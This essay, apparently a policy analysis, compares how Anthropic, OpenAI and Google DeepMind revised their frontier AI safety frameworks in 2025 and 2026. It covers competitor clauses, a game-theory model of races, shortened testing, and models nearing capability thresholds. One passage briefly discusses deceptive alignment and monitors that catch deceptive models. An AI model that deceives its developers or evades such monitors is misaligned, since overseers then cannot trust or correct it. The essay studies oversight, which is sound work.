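Each problem makes the others worse. Ambiguous test results give governments little reason to act, and without government action a company cannot meet the highest requirements. The original policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe. The company concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen",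 but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Its solution was to split the policy in two. One part contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others, and the other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several requirements moved from the company's own obligations to its recommendations:

| Capability | RSP 2.1 and 2.2 | RSP 3.0: Anthropic's own plan | RSP 3.0: recommendation for the industry |
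|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Helping expert teams make far worse weapons | Expected to need ASL-4 safeguards, not yet defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
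| Two years of AI progress in one | At least ASL-4 security | Ambitious security research, central records of AI development, published reports | Security near RAND's fourth level, and protection even against the company's own chief executive |

In RSP 3.0, Anthropic also narrowed its weapons thresholds from CBRN weapons to only chemical and biological ones. It did not explain the change in its announcement. OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier.

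In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers its models pose, the safeguards in place and the company's reasons for going ahead. It also covers models used only inside the company that pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report if its public version leaves out important information and it covers a model that could compress two years of progress into one. No model met that second condition in February 2026. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it grades its own progress.

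The company kept some commitments to delay. These appear in an appendix and depend on the company's lead over its competitors and on how careful those competitors are.

### Objections and replies

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read a draft of the policy before publication. He told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world's readiness. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The objection is serious because the fixed thresholds also allowed outsiders to check on Anthropic. A strong argument for safety is much harder to verify than a list of required controls, and Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's.

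Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in the same article that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also wrote in its announcement that it could have kept the old structure and defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would betray the purpose of the policy. It preferred to admit the problem openly before reaching the higher levels. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the old commitments would have held, but a less convincing one to the complaint that Anthropic dropped them just as they were about to matter.

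The political part of Anthropic's argument has another weakness. Anthropic treats government inaction as something it must adapt to, but its own policy was meant to help get governments to act. If a leading developer stopped work because it could not make its next model safe, it would give governments about the clearest warning a company can give. Anthropic's implicit response is that its test results are too uncertain to support such a warning, so its case depends more on the ambiguity of the thresholds than on the political climate.

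When Anthropic published RSP 3.0, it was in an open dispute with the Defense Department, which wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Two days later, Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This suggests that it did not relax its safety policy just to please Washington.

### Whether RSP 3.0 explains the 2025 revisions

RSP 3.0 shows that politics can contribute substantially to a major revision. The same pressure may have been at work in early 2025, when the companies were less open about it. Their silence is weak evidence against this, because Google DeepMind later copied legal wording into its framework without mentioning the law.

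In Anthropic's case, though, the texts count against this conclusion. RSP 2.1, published in March 2025, added a threshold for state weapons programmes and a firm requirement for ASL-4 security once AI research accelerated dramatically. Anthropic later judged demanding higher-level commitments of this kind impossible to keep without help from governments. It would not have added more of them if it had already given up on that help. Three weeks earlier, it had asked the White House to preserve the AI Safety Institute and prepare for mandatory testing, so it apparently still had some hope. When Anthropic later blamed the political climate, it reprinted its old reasons for RSP 2.1 and 2.2 in the same document without adding politics to them.

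Much of that climate also developed after the companies revised their frameworks. Congress debated the moratorium on state laws between May and July 2025, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. But the finished Action Plan of July 2025 supported safety testing. Anthropic welcomed this and other parts of the plan in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, while asking for transparency standards as well. In 2026, Anthropic complained that government progress had been slow over the previous three years, a period that includes nearly two years of the Biden administration.

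OpenAI and Google DeepMind have never given a comparable account, so the case that US policy influenced them has to rest on the texts of their frameworks. Anthropic's argument applies only to safeguards that no company can achieve alone. Most of what the other two loosened in 2025 concerned testing schedules, audits and the wording on pauses, and a company can keep strict rules on all of these without government help. The nearest parallel is in FSF 2.0, where Google DeepMind addressed its security recommendations to the whole industry and made its own adoption of them depend partly on rival developers, not on the US government. Anthropic adopted a similar division between industry recommendations and its own commitments a year later.

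## Competition between developers

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reserved the right to change their safeguards in response to what rivals do. OpenAI first did so in April 2025, and competition probably influenced its revision more than the other companies'. Frequent model releases help explain when OpenAI's new framework appeared and why it relies on automated tests. Anthropic had already published a clause of this kind in October 2024, before the US election and before DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed how close the race had become, so neither event can have given the industry the idea.

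### The releases of early 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding, and anyone could download its weights. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that "we will pull up some releases".

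The main releases of the next four months fell around the framework revisions as follows:

| Date in 2025 | Model release | Framework revision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek R1 | |
| 31 January | OpenAI o3-mini | |
| 4 February | | Google DeepMind, FSF 2.0 |
| 5 February | Google Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | |
| 24 February | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| 27 February | OpenAI GPT-4.5 | |
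| 25 March | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | |
| 31 March | | Anthropic, RSP 2.1 |
| 14 April | OpenAI GPT-4.1 | |
| 15 April | | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 |
| 16 April | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | |
| 14 May | | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 |
| 22 May | Anthropic Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | |

DeepSeek's R1 probably didn't prompt Google DeepMind's FSF 2.0, which came out only 15 days later. Google DeepMind published the framework a day before a model release, but the Paris summit explains the timing at least as well. Anthropic published RSP 2.1 five weeks after one model release and seven weeks before the next, so the timing of its releases doesn't explain the date.

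The link is clearest for OpenAI. Its safety report on o3 and o4-mini, published the day after version 2 of the framework, describes them as the first models released under that version. OpenAI presumably wanted the new rules in place for that launch. About 7% of days in the first five months of 2025 (11 of 151) fell within a day of an OpenAI release in the table. Counting the company's smaller launches would raise that figure.

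Competition may therefore have affected the date of OpenAI's framework by affecting the date of o3. But it isn't certain that rivals determined when o3 came out. On 4 April, Altman announced that OpenAI would now release o3 separately within a couple of weeks, and GPT-5 some months later. He said the plan had changed because GPT-5 was proving harder to put together than expected, though it would also be better, and because of the computing capacity it would need.

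### Shorter tests and a missing safety report

On 11 April, four days before OpenAI published its new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Staff and outside testers had only days to examine recent models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. METR, which also tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had relatively little time and used only simple supporting software.

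OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be right, because automated tests are faster and a company that releases models more often has more reason to build them. In its framework, OpenAI attributes its more frequent releases to advances in reasoning and does not mention pressure from rivals.

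OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. In May, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, added that the model did not introduce new ways of interacting with it or surpass o3 in intelligence.

This is consistent with the new framework, which covers a release only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. It is also consistent with OpenAI's promise, made the day after it released GPT-4.1, to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". But OpenAI decides which models count as frontier, so it can keep the promise while publishing less. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used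 technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety tests of powerful recent models.

Google was also slow, publishing a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March. Both cases suggest that documentation was among the first things to suffer when releases sped up, though neither shows that a company skipped tests its framework required.

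### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how competition can weaken safeguards even when every developer would prefer that everyone kept strict ones. Suppose two developers share a market worth 10. If both choose strict safeguards, or both choose loose ones, each gets 5. Strict safeguards slow a company down, so if only one is strict, it gets 2 and the other gets 8. Loose safeguards also carry a risk of disaster, and each developer that adopts them reduces both companies' payoffs by 2 on average.

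| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A is loose** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B are in what game theory calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by loosening its framework, regardless of what the other does. A gets 6 instead of 5 if B is strict, and 1 instead of 0 if B is loose, and the same holds for B. Both therefore loosen and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each if both had stayed strict.

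In this game, a developer gains by loosening whenever the business it wins or saves (here 3) is worth more than the extra harm it suffers (here 2). The developer does not count harm to anyone else. A strong new competitor could raise the first number, and a law that made developers pay for damage would raise the second. If each developer that loosened caused each company 4 in harm instead of 2, both would stay strict without any agreement.

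Real developers make this choice repeatedly, so A can make a conditional promise: it will stay strict as long as B does, and switch to loose safeguards for good if B loosens. B would now gain 1 in the first period by loosening, but lose 4 in every later period. If B gives each period a fraction *d* of the weight it gives the one before, it stays strict when

4*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 1, which means *d* ≥ 0.2

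So the promise works if B cares even moderately about the future. It fails if B thinks a few months' lead would settle the race permanently, because later periods would then hardly matter to B.

The same promise can also undo the strict outcome. Companies can't easily see each other's safeguards, so A may wrongly conclude that B has loosened. If A then loosens too, B responds, and both fall from 5 to 1. A third developer that never made the promise could have the same effect. DeepSeek, for example, had not signed the Seoul commitments.

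The argument changes if a second careless developer adds nothing to the danger. Suppose the first to loosen costs both companies 4, and the second adds no further cost:

| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A is loose** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Neither developer now gains by loosening its safeguards first, but each gains by loosening them if the other does. Their choices therefore depend largely on how much they trust each other. If A thinks B will be strict with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) with strict safeguards and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) with loose ones, so strict safeguards are better for A only if *p* is above 75%. A promise that the other developer can verify helps build that trust, while a vague one undermines it because it looks like preparation for an excuse.

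The second version roughly fits the risk of models helping with known biological weapons. Once anyone can download a model that gives such help freely, another such model makes little difference. The first version fits the risk from misaligned models better, because each careless developer adds another chance of losing control of a model.

### The three competitor clauses compared

In RSP 2.0, Anthropic put its clause in a footnote to the rules for changing the policy, and it repeated the clause word for word in RSP 2.1. Google DeepMind stated its condition in the introduction to FSF 2.0, and OpenAI covered the subject in a short section headed "Marginal risk".

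| | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 and 2.1 | Google DeepMind, FSF 2.0 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival does | Passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so puts the world at serious risk | Does not adopt similar protocols | Develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
| What the company may do | "lower the Required Safeguards" | Not adopt its own protocols | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" in that area |
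| Proof needed | None specified | None specified | Rigorous confirmation |
| Limit on added risk | None, because it assumes its own contribution would be small | None specified | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm |
| Limit relative to the rival | None | None | Stay more protective than the rival, and share information to show it |
| Public statement | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own | None specified | Acknowledge the adjustment |
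| Further duty | Invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate | None | None |

OpenAI's clause, the last of the three to appear, is the most restrictive. OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, find that its adjustment does not meaningfully increase risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic is blunter, writing that it might "lower" its safeguards where OpenAI writes "adjust". Anthropic is also the only one of the three that commits to lobbying for regulation in such a case. In game-theory terms, the aim of that lobbying is to change the payoffs for every developer.

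Anthropic and OpenAI promise strict safeguards unless a rival fails to match them, whereas Google DeepMind writes that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether" others across the field adopt similar ones. If every developer set this condition, none would have to adopt the protocols first. Google DeepMind reasons that frontier safety is a "global public good" and that its recommended security levels would be of limited social use unless the entire field applied them. It makes this point most strongly about AI that fully automates AI research, for which it recommends RAND's fourth security level but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it.

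That reasoning is sound for theft, because one company's expensive defences achieve little if a thief can take an equally capable model from a less secure company. Google DeepMind also applies the reasoning to deceptive alignment, where it is weaker. A monitor that catches one company's deceptive model removes a danger even if other companies have no monitor.

OpenAI's four conditions also constrain it less than they first appear to. The requirement that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's is easy to meet if the rival has none. The condition on overall risk matters most, and it becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous, because one more model then adds proportionally less risk. However, two developers with OpenAI's clause could not cause each other to weaken their safeguards, since neither may go below the other's level, and only a third, less careful developer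 could cause both to do so.

OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less conspicuous passage. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. OpenAI does not have to acknowledge this publicly or show that it is stricter than those companies. A careless rival could therefore influence OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

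The thresholds themselves are less exposed to competition. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares its models with the resources available in 2023, so a dangerous ability still counts even if a rival's model also has it. Google DeepMind, however, may change the security level it recommends at a threshold if a model is no more capable than widely available ones that have not demonstrably caused severe harm.

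### What the order of the clauses shows

Anthropic published its clause on 15 October 2024, three weeks before Trump won the election and three months before DeepSeek released R1. Its first policy, from September 2023, contained a much narrower exception. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

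Anthropic made its safeguards conditional before a deregulating president took office, which weakens explanations that start from the political turn of 2025. Its clause also depends on a government willing to act, because the company would have to ask for regulation if it used the clause. RSP 2.1 left the clause unchanged, so competition does not explain Anthropic's March 2025 changes.

The new administration's emphasis on winning the AI race may have made it easier for OpenAI to publish its clause in April 2025. But OpenAI also had a precedent in RSP 2.0, which it cited and which predates the administration.

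DeepSeek's success may have made the scenario easier to imagine. In early February 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the podcast ChinaTalk that R1 had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at blocking rare information about bioweapons. He added that he did not yet consider DeepSeek's models dangerous in this respect. OpenAI's clause was meant for later models. R1 probably could not have triggered it, because OpenAI did not think at the time that even its own best models could pose severe risks.

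### Objections to OpenAI's clause

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats from advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them that the company was using the clause to signal that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure really governed its decisions.

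Steven Adler's criticism in the same article was about the testing of fine-tuned models, not the clause. He gave his views on competition in posts on X in late January 2025, when he announced that he had left OpenAI. He called the situation "a really bad equilibrium" because even if one laboratory wanted to act responsibly, others would cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to speed up, as in the first version of the game. He hoped that laboratories would be candid about the regulation needed to stop this.

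The main defence of competitor clauses is that one developer's restraint may not lower the total risk. If a rival's model already gives novices the same dangerous help, OpenAI's refusals mostly send them elsewhere. Restraint can also reduce safety. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems. He warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

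The defence works only if the rival's model is a real substitute, meaning that it is about as capable, as easy to obtain and as poorly protected. OpenAI's condition on overall risk is meant to test for this, but OpenAI applies the test itself, at a time when it has a commercial reason to conclude that the condition is met. Marcus' claim that nothing is fixed goes too far, because the clause sets limits, but his worry about who applies them is harder to answer.

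An explicit clause also has an advantage over silence. All three companies are free to rewrite their frameworks under pressure, but OpenAI's clause commits it in advance to announcing the change and giving evidence. Whether this makes loosening less likely depends on whether OpenAI would have felt able to loosen without the clause, which nobody outside the company can know.

### Copying good practice

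Developers may also have revised their frameworks because they were learning from one another. OpenAI lists "updated frameworks from industry peers" among the sources of its revision and acknowledges particular ideas from Anthropic and Meta. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks in its first footnote. Anthropic wanted its policy to be "exportable" and chose its priorities partly through conversations in the Frontier Model Forum.

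Several changes appeared at one company after another:

| Change | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | October 2024 | May 2024 | April 2025 |
| Written case that safeguards are good enough | October 2024 | May 2024 for one level, February 2025 for all misuse thresholds | April 2025 |
| No separate threshold for AI that copies itself | October 2024 | February 2025 | April 2025 |
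| Looser testing schedule | October 2024 | February 2025 | April 2025 |

The order proves little, because these are the dates of the companies' major revisions, and any change that all three made in those revisions would appear in the same order. Shared advisers could also have produced the similarities. METR, for instance, helped shape Anthropic's policy and gave Google DeepMind comments on FSF 2.0.

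Meta published its framework in early February 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. Ten weeks later, OpenAI published criteria that it credited partly to Meta's framework. Unless OpenAI had seen a draft, it was still working on these criteria, a central part of its own framework, after Meta published. The Paris deadline thus seems to have influenced OpenAI indirectly, by leading Meta to publish a framework that OpenAI could use.

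Copying explains the new safeguards better than a race to the bottom does. A company that cared only about speed would not have borrowed Anthropic's idea of a written report on safeguards, which takes work and can delay a release, or attached stricter conditions to its competitor clause than Anthropic had. But companies can also copy leniency. After Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule and explained why, its rivals could do the same with less embarrassment. The looser testing rules could therefore reflect copying, competition or both.

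### Anthropic's commitments of 2026

In RSP 3.0, Anthropic replaced its footnote with an appendix on competitors. It covers three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, defined for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
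- **Competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay until it can.
- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

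The third commitment makes copying good practice a rule. The second is a conditional promise like the one in the game, and can help keep safeguards strict if developers can verify each other's safety. Anthropic hopes such commitments will help avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom, but expects that it often won't have enough information to know which situation applies.

In the appendix to the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay only if it is well ahead or its competitors are careful. It makes no promise to delay in the situation that worries critics most, when competitors are close behind and at least one is careless. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have kept its safeguards by default but might have lowered them in that situation. The change brings Anthropic closer to Google DeepMind's 2025 position. Version 3.4, which Anthropic published in July 2026, still has an appendix with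 the same title.

RSP 3.0 requires Anthropic to be more open when it relies on what competitors are doing. If the risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by saying that rivals pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with them. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Whether OpenAI has used its clause

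OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause by 5 December 2026. It would have had to announce doing so, and no announcement is known. OpenAI could apply the baseline-risk passage without telling anyone, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence of whether it has applied that passage.

In 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards for cybersecurity, the area where its models had become most dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in this area. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security for work on Astra models and paused much of that work until it met the standard. This is evidence that competitive pressure does not always override safety concerns, but it only partly tests the clause, which applies only when a rival has a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

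### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

By September 2026, people at the leading companies were saying they could not safely slow the race alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that, at a staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

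In an essay published the same month, Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses on AI that improves itself because this is the only way to stay at the frontier. But he does not necessarily think that greatly accelerating such research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. He wants commitments such as the Preparedness Framework and the RSP to become "widely mandated safety bars", enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

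Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, but they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) summarises the two main principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers must show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

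Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. Perplexity takes little computation and is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text and divides it into words the same way. But it would not measure some of what makes models dangerous. Advances in reasoning can bring new capabilities with less training than before, and better tools can make a model more capable without changing how well it predicts text.

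The 2025 clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival is careless, whereas the proposed shared limits would require the rival to become more careful. OpenAI argues that without such limits cautious laboratories would fall behind, and reports that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

Constantin notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to one that did not. These omissions matter because shared limits depend on developers trusting each other. In the second version of the game, strict safeguards were the better choice only if a developer was more than 75% sure its rival would use them too, and it is hard to see how developers could be that confident without inspections or penalties.

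## Lessons from use and models nearing the thresholds

By early 2025, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each tested several models under their first frameworks and learned which of their rules were hard to follow. Tests were also beginning to suggest that one of the next models might cross a capability threshold, which would require its developer to apply safeguards it had so far mostly only described.

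Lessons from use and approaching thresholds should lead to different revisions. A company that has learned from testing will mostly rewrite its testing procedures, and can do so at any time. A company whose model is about to cross a threshold has a reason to rewrite the safeguards attached to that threshold before releasing the model. Experience explains much of what the three companies changed, but little of the timing. An approaching threshold explains both of Anthropic's 2025 revisions well and probably contributed to OpenAI's, but it explains Google DeepMind's FSF 2.0 less well.

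### Anthropic's review of its first year

Anthropic gave the most detailed account of what it had learned. When it published RSP 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic also listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the first version:

| Shortfall | Anthropic's defence | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline | The extra days made the tests better | Extended the interval to six months |
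| It replaced the placeholder autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy | The new tests were stronger, and the old rule was ambiguous | Removed the ambiguity |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | The risk of a large underestimate was low | Began tracking such gaps |
| In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer | No available technique could predict the buffer with confidence | Dropped the requirement, noting that such predictions may become necessary later |

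The third shortfall affects how far anyone can trust the results. One of the missing techniques was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing before it answers. Another was best-of-N, in which testers let the model try a task N times and keep the best attempt. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

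1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Testers who allow only one attempt could therefore judge a model harmless when a user who kept trying would usually get what they wanted from it.

The buffer posed a harder problem. Anthropic's tests were supposed to give warning while a model still needed at least six times as much effective compute to reach a threshold. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute was growing roughly 35-fold a year, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes about six months. Its testers therefore had to judge what a model half a year ahead would be able to do, and in practice they relied on observation and rough predictions.

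Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track whether it followed them. It had missed a three-month deadline by three days and responded by extending it to six months, when a short grace period would have solved the problem. Its stronger argument for flexibility was that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, though a sceptic could reply that a year of experience should make a company's rules more definite. Dropping the buffer is easier to defend, because a company cannot honestly promise a margin it cannot measure.

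Anthropic also assessed its own compliance, and it found that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. But the review shows that a company can loosen its rules simply because of its experience trying to follow them.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI said they had learned

Google DeepMind reported much less. Its February 2025 announcement said FSF 2.0 drew on work with outside experts and on applying the first version to models such as Gemini 2.0, but it didn't list any failures or explain which lessons led to which changes.

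Google DeepMind could have learned the need for only some of its changes from testing Gemini 2.0. It had practised running its warning tests, but it had not yet had to release or secure a model that it judged to be past one of its thresholds. It could have found the testing schedule a nuisance in practice, and it dropped the schedule without explanation. But it could hardly have learned from these tests which RAND security level suits a model that automates AI research, and it credits "wider research" for the security levels. The section on deceptive alignment likewise covered abilities that the company expected to matter later.

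OpenAI had announced its revision in advance. In a 7 February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had spent the past year gathering insights from real-world testing, expert feedback and new research. It was "actively working" on a revised framework, with changes to its risk thresholds and safeguards, and planned to publish it later that year. The revision was therefore under way at least 67 days before publication, and before most of that spring's model releases. OpenAI gave no month for publication, so something else may have determined the April timing.

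The most concrete lesson OpenAI reported was that its testing had to become more automated. In April, OpenAI listed six releases for which it had published findings under the framework: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The last four had come out within five weeks in January and February 2025. Experts who spend weeks probing one model cannot keep up with that pace. But automated tests measure only what somebody thought to test and can grade by machine. OpenAI keeps its expert-led deep dives partly to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

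OpenAI had created some of this problem itself, because slower testing would have been less of an obstacle if it had released models less often. The lesson is therefore hard to separate from competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new framework followed reports of much shorter safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

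### Shared advisers

The companies were also learning from some of the same people. The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and its American counterpart tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. In November 2024, the UK institute held a conference near San Francisco with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, on how companies could put the Seoul commitments into practice. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by three of the institute's researchers, Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, then surveyed current thinking on risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance.

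Their survey came out in March 2025, a month after FSF 2.0, and much of it describes what companies were already doing. It is therefore better evidence that a common body of advice existed than of what caused the revisions, though the institute's staff may well have given the same advice privately beforehand.

Anthropic writes that it designed its policy in the spirit of a framework METR introduced in 2023, and that it also drew on policy proposals from the UK, the EU and the US. All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which gave them a place to compare their approaches. The Forum published a brief on the components of a safety framework in November 2024.

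Advice of this kind can explain why companies came to write similar things, such as structured arguments that their safeguards are good enough, but it explains the timing less well. A round of meetings in November could have prompted several companies to start revising over the same winter, though each would have finished at its own pace. Anthropic had completed its major rewrite before the conference, and none of the three companies cited the conference as a reason for its revision.

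### How close the models were

In the safety reports that accompanied their models in early 2025, the companies gave their first clear warnings that a threshold was near:

| Model | Biological or CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (report of 24 February) | Below the threshold for ASL-3, with a "substantial probability" that the next model would need it | No formal threshold, only continuing assessment |
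| OpenAI's deep research (report of 25 February) | Medium, but "on the cusp" of High | Medium, a first for an OpenAI model |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (released 25 March) | Below the threshold | Below the threshold, but past an alert level |

Anthropic based its warning partly on trials with human participants. People who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat better on tasks that stood in for weapons development than people without it, but their plans still contained critical mistakes. OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to cross the biological threshold soon if current trends continued. Google DeepMind warned about cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done well enough that the company thought a later version might reach the first cyber uplift threshold within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

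The two warnings about biology proved accurate. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI's models were further from its cyber threshold. In capture-the-flag exercises, a hacker must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice system. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models went from scoring 27% on these exercises in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI only then began planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

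This difference gives a rough test of whether nearness to a threshold affected OpenAI's April 2025 revision. If it did, the changes should be largest where the models were closest to a threshold, and this was partly the case. Zvi Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI had improved its biological thresholds and left the cyber ones essentially unchanged. OpenAI also replaced its method for judging safeguards, which it would otherwise have had to rely on as soon as a model reached High. The new rules were in place three months before OpenAI had to apply them to ChatGPT agent. But OpenAI also raised its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which no model was close to, and removed persuasion from the framework, so nearness was not the only influence.

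FSF 2.0 fits this explanation worst. Google DeepMind published it seven weeks before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company may have had internal forecasts, but the framework recommended only RAND's second security level for the threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro was approaching. Its most demanding recommendations were for AI research, where the company had not reported that a model was nearing a threshold.

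### Why Anthropic needed a higher threshold in March

RSP 2.1 added thresholds that Anthropic had promised, at a time when no model had yet needed ASL-3. Under the policy, when Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold, it must upgrade to ASL-3 and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. The promised thresholds therefore had to be ready before the first such assessment.

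RSP 2.0 had no weapons threshold above the one that triggered ASL-3, so the follow-up assessment would have had no defined threshold to test against. In February, Anthropic reported that its next model might well need ASL-3. Five weeks later, it added CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards 52 days after that, having concluded that the model did not need ASL-4.

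Anthropic did not say it made the update to prepare for its next model. It said the update clarified which capabilities would require more than ASL-3. The two explanations are compatible, though, and preparing for the next model explains the timing better than a promise without a date does. The update also shows that an approaching threshold can lead a company to add to its rules.

### The insider footnote in RSP 2.2

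Anthropic's next revision moved in the opposite direction. The ASL-3 security standard requires a company to be highly protected against non-state attackers who try to steal a model's weights. These attackers include employees, within limits that Anthropic sets in a footnote.

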